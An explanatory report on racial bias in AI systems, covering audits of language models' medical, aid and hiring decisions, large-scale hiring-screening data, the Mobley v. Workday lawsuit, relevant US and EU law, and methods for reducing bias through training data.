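Generated faces can also affect decisions about real applicants. Alvero and colleagues had 570 Americans rate candidates for a customer service job. Some saw the twelve real candidates mixed with eight profiles that had very attractive AI-generated faces. This group advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who saw only ordinary photographs. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

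The researchers chose the generated faces for their attractiveness, so typical generated faces might have a smaller effect. They also didn't match the generated and ordinary faces by race or report results by the candidate's race. If generators give White people the most flattering faces, the contrast could hurt some groups of real applicants more than others, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

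## Medical advice and aid decisions

A racial difference in a model's medical advice is an error only when race is not legitimately relevant to the question. Patients with the same symptoms should usually get the same advice whatever their race, but some diseases are more common in some populations. Hiring is different, because job applicants with the same record should get the same decision whatever their race.

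### When race is relevant

A patient's background can change how likely a disease is before any test. Doctors then revise the odds with each new finding:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A symptom's likelihood ratio is how many times as common the symptom is in people with a disease as in people without it. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients in one group and 2% in another, and a symptom has a likelihood ratio of 10. The symptom raises the chance of disease to about 9% in the first group and 17% in the second, so a model may be right to suggest a test sooner for the second group. But if the model uses a rate of 10% for the second group instead of 2%, it will put the chance at 53%.

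*Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* cites a study in which GPT-4 overestimated how common prostate cancer, hypertension, HIV/AIDS and sarcoidosis are among Black people, though its estimates for colon cancer were close to the real figures.

Race is irrelevant to other questions, such as whether a broken thigh bone hurts or whether a family can pay its rent. The law can also determine whether race may be considered. US lenders may not consider race even if it would help them predict who will repay. But the Indian Health Service can ask whether a patient belongs to a recognised tribe, which US law treats as a political status, not a race.

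### How medical text carries racial errors

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. A standard equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which would raise an estimate of 55 to 64. Doctors usually look for chronic kidney disease when the estimate is below 60, so the multiplier could delay a diagnosis. Medical societies have since rejected the adjustment, and the 2021 equation does not use race.

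The old equation remains in textbooks and articles from the intervening years. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, point out that models train on such material without assessing its quality. Training on next-word prediction rewards a model for reproducing the formula that authors usually give, and even an article explaining why doctors abandoned the multiplier may print the old equation.

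False beliefs about pain can enter a corpus in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents endorsed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. Even if doctors never write such a belief down, it can affect the treatment they record.

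Medical records can also contain a racial disparity even if they include no false statements about race. In the hospital data behind *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Black people made up 41% of the 8,114 patients with schizophrenia and 29% of the 20,891 other psychiatric patients. A model trained on these records would learn the association between race and schizophrenia whether it came from illness, referral patterns or biased diagnosis.

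### What chatbots repeated in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. Physicians checked the answers for debunked claims and found some from every chatbot. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended a race-based equation for kidney function even when the question didn't mention race. When asked about lung capacity, the chatbots mentioned race only if the question did. All four gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness.

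The chatbots did better on notorious false claims. All of them rejected the idea that White people have larger brains, and nearly all correctly explained that race is a social category. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected answers on sensitive topics where misinformation is well known. If so, technical errors would remain, because a rater without medical training could easily miss an outdated equation.

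A model can also add racial details to a patient's history. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* examined GPT-3.5's reports on 200 patients and found that 16 of them reworded the patient's information in a biased way. In one example, the model associated Black male patients with a safari trip in South Africa.

*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) compared GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro with 222 medical trainees, using the questions from the 2016 pain study. GPT-4 endorsed 9% of the false beliefs, Gemini Pro 24%, and the trainees 12%. Pain ratings didn't differ significantly by the patient's race. Deb and Rodman still conclude that models underestimate Black patients' pain when they endorse false beliefs, but the analysis behind this conclusion pools the models with the trainees, so the trainees could account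 for the result.

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the old kidney multiplier remained in slightly newer models. They invented 20,000 patients, gave each model a patient's age, sex, creatinine level and race, and asked for an estimate of kidney function. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the medical one to the answers.

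| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | What an estimate of 55 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 55 |

GPT-4's multiplier is very close to the old one, so medical text is the obvious source. But GPT-4's average estimate was 112, while the 2009 equation's was 97, so the model was not simply applying that equation. Listing race among only four facts may also have made the models more likely to use it. Newer versions have replaced all three models, so the table doesn't show how chatbots behave in late 2026.

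### Pain treatment in newer models

In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models on cases where race should make no difference. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some models under several settings, such as with reasoning on or off, for a total of 24 configurations.

Fifty cases came from Q-Pain, a set of vignettes by a clinician. For each, the model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid and, if so, whether to give a low or high dose. In six emergency and post-operative cases, it rated the pain and chose a type of painkiller. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. The prompt either stated the race or gave only a name, and the researchers compared every group with White men.

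In a trial run of the audit, when a case included the patient's own pain rating, the four models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers, which left little room for bias to appear. The researchers therefore replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing.

The main part of the audit produced 58,080 responses and 1,386 comparisons between groups. Only 25 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and none remained significant after correction for the full number of tests. A less strict correction, applied separately within each configuration and outcome, left six significant differences. All six favoured Black patients over White men and came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

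| Model | Patients | Outcome | Difference from White men | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black men | Pain rating | +0.15 points | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black men | Pain rating | +0.15 points | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black men | Opioid offered | +10.3 percentage points | 4.0 to 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black women | Opioid offered | +10.0 percentage points | 3.3 to 17.3 |
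| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black women | Pain rating | +0.16 points | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Beam 501B | Black women | Pain rating | +0.17 points | 0.08 to 0.27 |

The differences in pain ratings are far too small to matter clinically, but the opioid gap could matter if it is real. With reasoning on, DeepSeek offered White men an opioid in 84% of responses, while the clinician recommended offering one at the low dose in all 50 cases. White men therefore missed the recommended treatment more often.

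The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings. In the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a gap of more than a quarter of a point. The evidence is less certain for opioid decisions, where some comparisons could not rule out gaps of about 16 percentage points. Because every Q-Pain case called for an opioid, the audit can't show whether models give one group opioids it doesn't need.

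The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's race. For the same White male patients, Llama 3.2 3B recommended the high dose in 93% of responses and Gemma 3 12B in 6%. Gemma's high-dose rate rose by 25 percentage points when the same model was run through a different service.

Gemma rated pain slightly higher for every other group of names than for the White men's names, but nearly all of the difference came from one White name, Greg Baker. An audit with only one name per group could have mistaken the effect of that name for a racial pattern.

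An earlier test with the Q-Pain cases found significant differences between race and gender groups in the answers of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews suggest that post-training has since removed the most direct form of this bias. They didn't test that explanation, and their prompts required short, structured answers. Longer notes or patients' own words, including dialect, could still reveal a difference.

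### Emergency and psychiatric advice

A study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* seems to contradict the pain results. Nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+.

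*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 500 cases, suggests that race had only a small effect on urgency scores. Across the nine models, labelling a patient Black raised the score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Homelessness had a much larger effect on whether GPT-4o said a patient needed a mental health assessment. Describing the patient as unhoused raised that score by 0.84, although the question had only two possible answers.

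These figures compare each group with a patient whose background the prompt left out, so they don't measure the gap between Black and White patients. It is also unclear whether a higher urgency score harms anyone. It could mean faster care or an unnecessary procedure, and the test data didn't show what the patient turned out to need.

Young and Matthews cite a 2026 study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues that used patients' outcomes. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led models to change priorities in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance status did not. Vohra and Ravikiran's triage test also found no significant racial gap. Race may still matter in combination with sex. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps in triage between groups defined by both.

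Exam questions have a known answer, so errors are easier to identify. FairMedQA, another benchmark that Young and Matthews cite, has 4,806 pairs of medical questions that differ in the patient's demographic details. Across twelve models, accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. In a separate 2026 experiment, adding such details changed 20.3% of answers. For comparison, one team found that repeating the same request changed the answer 2.5% to 23.7% of the time, depending on the model.

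The psychiatric evidence is weaker. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on ten cases in which the prompt omitted the patient's race, implied it or stated that the patient was African American. Two psychologists judged that the models often proposed worse treatment when race was stated or implied, though the diagnoses hardly changed. Lutton (2025) reports in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* that the bias was greatest in the schizophrenia cases.

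The design yields 120 outputs, one for each combination of model, case and condition. Without repeated answers, nobody can tell how much of the difference was ordinary variation. There was also no White comparison patient. The results justify a larger test, especially given the skew in psychiatric records, but they don't establish how common the problem is.

A much larger study, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, analysed 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black patients than for White patients (by 0.016 points) and gave them a slightly worse prognosis (by 0.055 points). Race should have made no difference because the X-ray was the same, but errors this small would hardly affect a patient.

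### Charitable aid

Requests for charity are a simpler case, because race has no bearing on need. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent and education, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide. Lukk then made 600 requests from these appeals, using only the applicants' names to indicate one of four racial groups and one of two genders. Fourteen models rated requests from 1 to 5, ranked several against each other, or divided $10,000 among the applicants.

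| Applicants compared with White ones | Rated one at a time | Ranked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower (not significant) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

Only the penalty for Asian applicants in the rankings is statistically clear, so the reversal is narrower than a general shift against minorities. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't find it in hiring.

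The models divided the money more evenly when the comparison was obvious. The typical model split it equally every time when the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, but in only 2% of cases when each applicant also had a different story. The average racial gap grew from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of an equal share if four people split $10,000.

Lukk suggests that models may recognise the obvious version as a bias test or have seen similar examples in training. As with identical job applications, equal treatment may also simply be the right answer. The growth in the gap is hard to interpret too, because Lukk averaged its size in each model regardless of direction. If one model gave White applicants $100 more and another gave them $100 less, the average would be $100, not zero. Random variation therefore raises the average, and can raise it more once the stories differ and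 the models stop splitting the money equally.

The reason an applicant needed aid had a much larger effect than race. Applicants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those whose hardship came from a poor choice. Applicants whose need came from a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, received $795 more if they said they were in recovery. Lukk notes that people judge need in much the same way, but doesn't argue that a model should.

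## Hiring tools in use and the people who follow their advice

Laboratory audits of models change one signal of an applicant's race and keep the rest of the application the same. Real applicants differ in many ways, so auditors of a tool in use usually start by comparing how often it selects members of each racial group. The largest such study covers software that isn't a generative model. The main experiment on how people respond to racially biased hiring advice used simulated recommendations.

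### The four-fifths rule

Adverse impact, the usual US measure, compares each group with the one that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the rule to millions of real applications. They also required the gap to be statistically significant:

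z = difference between the two rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. With 100 applicants in each group, selection rates of 60% and 45% give a z of 2.1, so the tool has an adverse impact. With 40 in each group, z is 1.3, so the same gap could easily be chance.

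The rule can miss discrimination. The two groups in Kline and colleagues' experiment were equally qualified by design, yet the average gap among the large employers would pass, with a ratio of 0.92. GPT-3.5-turbo's interview decisions in Gao and colleagues' audit would also pass, with a ratio of about 0.98. A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination either, since an employer may be able to show that its test measures something the job requires.

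### How pooled results hide a gap

The result also depends on which applications the auditor counts together. In this invented example, a vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

| Job | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agent | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 for White applicants |
| Financial analyst | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
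| Both jobs together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled rates are equal across racial groups. Favouring Black applicants for call centre jobs does not help a Black applicant who wants to be an analyst.

Pooling results across jobs can also hide gaps that all disadvantage the same group. Suppose a tool advances 50% of White applicants for each of ten equally popular jobs. It also advances 50% of Black applicants for nine of them, but only 30% for the tenth. The impact ratio is 0.6 for the tenth job but 0.96 for all ten combined.

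### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The company had no power to edit or veto the research.

Applicants to employers that use pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The classifier then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

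The study is evidence about deployed screening at scale, but it can't show that a model inherited racial bias from text, because the classifier isn't generative and doesn't learn from web pages. The classifier does learn from an employer's earlier choices. If an employer has mostly hired one racial group, and groups differ slightly in how they play the games, the classifier could learn to prefer that group's style of play. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

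The table compares the pooled results with those for separate positions. The researchers included a position only if at least 30 of its applicants reported their race. The last column adjusts for the large number of tests.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
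| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

Every pooled ratio passes, which agrees with an earlier analysis by the company's researchers. But 82 of the 772 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.87% of all those Black people submitted. For Asian applicants, the corresponding share was 14.74%, or 115,317 applications.

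Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions is 30.70%.

If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-selected group in each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. That is about 29 more for every 100 applications Black people sent to these positions, and about 25 more for every 100 from Asian people.

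Few positions had an adverse impact on White applicants, so pooling probably hid the gaps mainly by mixing positions that had large gaps with positions that had small ones, as in the ten-job example. The summary's example of warehouse and finance jobs, whose opposite gaps cancel out, is less like the actual data. Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions.

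The company had tried to remove adverse impact from each classifier during training, and the games contain no obvious information about race, but these precautions weren't enough. An employer therefore can't assume a tool is fair just because its developer left race out or tested it before release.

Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants. Bommasani and colleagues reasonably expect this to make their count of affected applications too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants also lived in countries where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force, and London was the most common city in the data.

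The researchers couldn't measure how well anyone would have done the job, so they don't know whether the scores predicted performance. They also don't know whether another test would have served the employers equally well with a smaller racial gap.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, one person may fail the same screening again and again. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when the tool turns someone down for every position they apply to. If the decisions were independent, the chance of this would be:

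chance of systemic rejection = rejection rate at position 1 × rejection rate at position 2 × …

If each position independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, someone who applied to four would have a 3.1% chance of being rejected by all of them. In the data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected by all of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate in their own comparison and still found that systemic rejection was more common than independent decisions would produce, however many applications people sent.

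One reason an applicant may get similar results from different employers is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 classifiers in use at more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies sharing a classifier would get the same score at both.

Shared software may not explain all of the excess, because employers judging independently would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. As a check, the researchers looked for systemic rejection in Kline and colleagues' data and found no more than would be expected if employers decided independently. But the applicants in that data were fictitious, with randomly varied work histories and schools, so there was no consistently weak candidate for every employer to reject. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of shared software from the effect of real differences between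 people.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 classifiers, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply for only some positions, so the researchers simulated applications to positions similar to those each person had applied for. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

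These rates are for applicants of all races together, but they may matter for race because a small gap can grow over repeated decisions. The pooled rejection rates were 47.5% for Black applicants and 41.7% for White applicants. Even if four decisions were independent, 5.1% of Black applicants and 3.0% of White applicants would be rejected all four times. A Black applicant would be about two-thirds more likely to be rejected every time, even though the gap at each step is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

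### What people do with biased advice

A recommendation affects an applicant only if the employer acts on it. Bommasani and colleagues count applicants who aren't recommended as rejected, because the average position attracts 2,404 applications, too many for a recruiter to read. They cite other research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people software ranked in the bottom half. Human reviewers can therefore change the outcome for some applicants, at least when they have time to read the applications.

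Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers correct a racial bias. The analysis covers 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 screening scenarios for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose the fifth candidate.

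The candidates were all men, and their names and membership in student or cultural groups signalled their race. Half of the occupations were high-status, such as construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

The researchers wrote the experiment's recommendations to a plan rather than taking them from a real AI system. Participants saw no advice, neutral advice, or advice with a moderate or severe racial bias. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied the preference for White candidates that they measured in three embedding models, then created a second version that favoured the other group to the same degree. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

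Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so every shortlist had either a White or a non-White majority. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with a White majority.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
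| Recommends only White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommends only non-White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

People followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the advice.

The 90% figure is the share of shortlists with a White majority, not the share of interviews that went to White candidates. Each of those shortlists still includes one non-White candidate. If the share is 90.4%, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each non-White candidate has a 55% chance. The impact ratio is 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold, among people who showed no clear racial preference without advice.

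The experiment probably exaggerates how readily an experienced recruiter would follow biased advice. Participants had little time and no employer to answer to, and the four candidates were so similar that the recommendation was the most useful way to tell them apart. A recruiter might resist advice to reject somebody who was clearly better. But participants' hiring experience didn't noticeably change how they responded, and even those who called the advice poor partly followed it. For high-status jobs, this group chose White-majority shortlists about 45 percentage points less often when the advice was severely biased against White candidates.

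Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when the same key stands for a racial group and for high or low status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first seemed to weaken stereotyped choices. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0 percentage points and preference for Hispanic candidates by 12.7. For low-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6 points.

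The paper's summary presents this as an increase of up to 13% in choices that go against a stereotype, but the evidence is weak. The order of the tasks had a significant effect in combination with job status, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. Nothing in the analysis suggests that the test made people more resistant to biased advice in particular. An employer shouldn't rely on the test as a safeguard.

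Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which employers who followed an algorithm found better or less conventional applicants. They also cite a study at a large company where people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgements than people who decided alone.

### The missing evidence on generative tools

As of December 2026, no researcher appears to have published field results broken down by race for a generative model that screens or interviews job applicants. The pymetrics records come from real hiring, but they cover a different kind of software. Wilson and colleagues studied human reviewers who received advice that was not written by a model.

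This gap matters because a generative screener could be better or worse than either study suggests. It reads résumés and transcripts, so its output can be affected by names and dialect, which a game doesn't contain. It may also write a summary that influences the recruiter more than a simple recommendation would. To measure the result, researchers would need selection rates by race for each position and records of what recruiters did after reading the output. Only vendors and employers are likely to have both, and a lawsuit against one vendor shows how hard they can be to get.

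### The case against Workday

Workday, a California company, sells recruiting software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the complaint says that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Some rejections arrived within an hour of his application and outside business hours.

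In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact. Under this theory, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes one group without a good enough business reason. Lin found it plausible that the software had rejected Mobley automatically because of something other than his qualifications. When deciding whether to dismiss claims, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling isn't evidence that they are.

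The age claims in the case have advanced furthest. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of older applicants to pursue them together, but that decision doesn't cover the race claims. Workday had speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, and Judge Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep them from hearing about the case.

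On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin let claims against Workday under California law proceed, even for people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the procedure for adding it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Mobley's federal race claim continues.

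In the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, dated July 6, 2026, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a decision on the age claims. No court has decided whether the software discriminates by race.

Workday denies the allegations. It told reporters that its technology considers only qualifications, not race or other protected traits, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. But the pymetrics results show that software can favour one group even if it never receives an applicant's race. Workday's claim about testing would be more persuasive if it released the results. Law360 reported on June 1 that a judge had ruled that attorney–client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, so Workday doesn't have to give it to the plaintiffs.

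### What the law requires of employers and vendors

In April 2025, US President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

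On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pushed employers towards racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. An employer that fears a lawsuit might adjust its selections by race. But under the guidelines, employers can also defend a test that has an adverse impact by showing that it is job-related, so equal selection rates aren't the only way to comply.

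The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines and has sent its plan to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workers. Bommasani and colleagues had wanted regulators to collect more data than those reports contain.

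Title VII of the Civil Rights Act would still allow disparate-impact claims if the guidelines were withdrawn, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for disparate impact. The main legal pressure on vendors now comes from private plaintiffs such as Mobley and from state and city law.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use covered hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by race and sex, and to publish a summary, but it sets no minimum ratio. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found the law had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. They also note that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers and appears to let the auditor combine them. An audit of combined data could have given pymetrics a clean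 result.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which creates duties for both the vendor and the employer. One of the Act's safeguards is human oversight, but Wilson and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that a reviewer will notice a racial skew in the software's advice without other checks. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months, so that date may no longer apply.

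## Changing the data and the training to reduce bias

An employer can test a screening model for racial bias, but only someone who can train the model can remove the bias from it. Developers can intervene at several stages, from choosing the training corpus to editing the finished model. Later interventions are usually cheaper, but by then the model has already learned from its corpus.

### Choosing and filtering the corpus

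The most direct remedy is to delete the text from which a model learns an association. In the invented corpus used earlier to explain PMI, 60 of 10,000 sentences about a racial group contained a certain trait word, compared with the 20 expected by chance. Deleting 40 of the 60 would remove almost all of that association. But a developer would have to repeat this for thousands of word pairs, and many of the deleted sentences might be history, news or rebuttals of the stereotype. For example, deleting every sentence that links "black" with "custody" would remove a lot of reporting on police violence. Developers can also rebalance a corpus by training more often on some sources and less often on others.

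Yahia and colleagues examined how much the choice of training text matters by comparing 25 models from DataDecide, a public collection. The models share a design, have about a billion parameters each and were each trained on 100 billion word fragments. They differ only in the sources, filters and proportions used to build the training corpus.

The recipes produced similar overall patterns of bias. For example, all 25 models preferred the stereotype in at least 67% of the disability pairs in CrowS-Pairs, and none preferred it in more than half of the sexual orientation pairs. For race, scores ranged from 50.8% to 59.1% on CrowS-Pairs and from 54.5% to 61.8% on StereoSet.

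Those ranges suggest that a better recipe could help, but chance alone can produce almost as much variation. On CrowS-Pairs, the race scores had a standard deviation of 2.28 percentage points across the 25 recipes and 2.25 across the ten Pythia models that differed only by chance. On StereoSet, the figures were 1.76 and 1.10, so the recipe may matter somewhat more there. The comparison is rough because the Pythia models are smaller, but a developer who picked the recipe with the best race score could easily be picking one that scored well by chance.

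Cleaning the training data by removing posts from Reddit, the discussion site, moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Other changes had similarly inconsistent effects. The table shows how many percentage points each one changed the overall score, which covers all types of bias. Dolma, Falcon+CC and DCLM-Baseline are collections of training text.

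| Change to the data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma | +0.12 | −0.57 |
| Remove computer code from Dolma | +0.90 | +0.62 |
| Remove FLAN, a set of instructions and answers, from Dolma | −0.89 | +0.43 |
| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC by quality score | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by the same score | −1.85 | +1.00 |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by educational value | −7.15 | −1.95 |

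Each underlying score has a margin of error of more than two points either way, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Mixing sources didn't have a consistent effect either. As the share of DCLM-Baseline in a mixture with Dolma rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points, the StereoSet score went from 61.0% to 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%.

### Why there is no simple cleaning rule

Removing one source of text can weaken one stereotype and strengthen another. Suppose a forum supplies 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences about a racial group. The word "lazy" appears in 60 of the 10,000 sentences, 10 of them from the forum. Deleting the forum raises the word's rate from 0.6% to about 0.63%, because people on the forum used it slightly less often than other writers did. The word "violent" appears in 40 sentences, 30 of them from the forum, so the same deletion cuts its rate from 0.4% to about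 0.13%. A benchmark with many pairs about laziness would then show more bias, and one with many pairs about violence would show less. This may have happened with Reddit, though nobody has traced the changes in the race scores to particular passages.

The educational filter produced the lowest CrowS-Pairs score of any recipe, 52.0%, but had only a small effect on StereoSet. Neither benchmark measures whether a filter removes African American English (AAE). FineWeb-Edu, which relies on such a filter, had the smallest share of AAE of the corpora that Deas and colleagues reported on. Filtering this way could improve a stereotype score while leaving the model with even fewer examples of the English that many Black Americans write.

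Changing the recipe also means pretraining the model again, which is the most expensive way to test whether a filter helps. Developers can try recipes on small models first, as DataDecide does, but because chance affects the results this much, they would need several training runs for each recipe.

Rebalancing the training data may be more promising for image models. Maluleke and colleagues found that older image generators reproduced the racial mix of their training pictures quite closely, so changing that mix should change the output, at least before a user adjusts the settings.

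### Adding copies with the group swapped

Counterfactual data augmentation adds text to the training data instead of removing it. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) give the example of pairing "he is a doctor" with "she is a doctor" so that both appear equally often.

Suppose a trait word appears in 60 of 10,000 sentences about one racial group (0.6%) and in 100 of 50,000 about another (0.2%). If a developer copies every sentence and swaps the group in the copy, each group ends up with 60,000 sentences, and the trait word appears in 160 of them (0.27%). Both groups now have the same association with the word, but the method adds 60,000 sentences to the training data.

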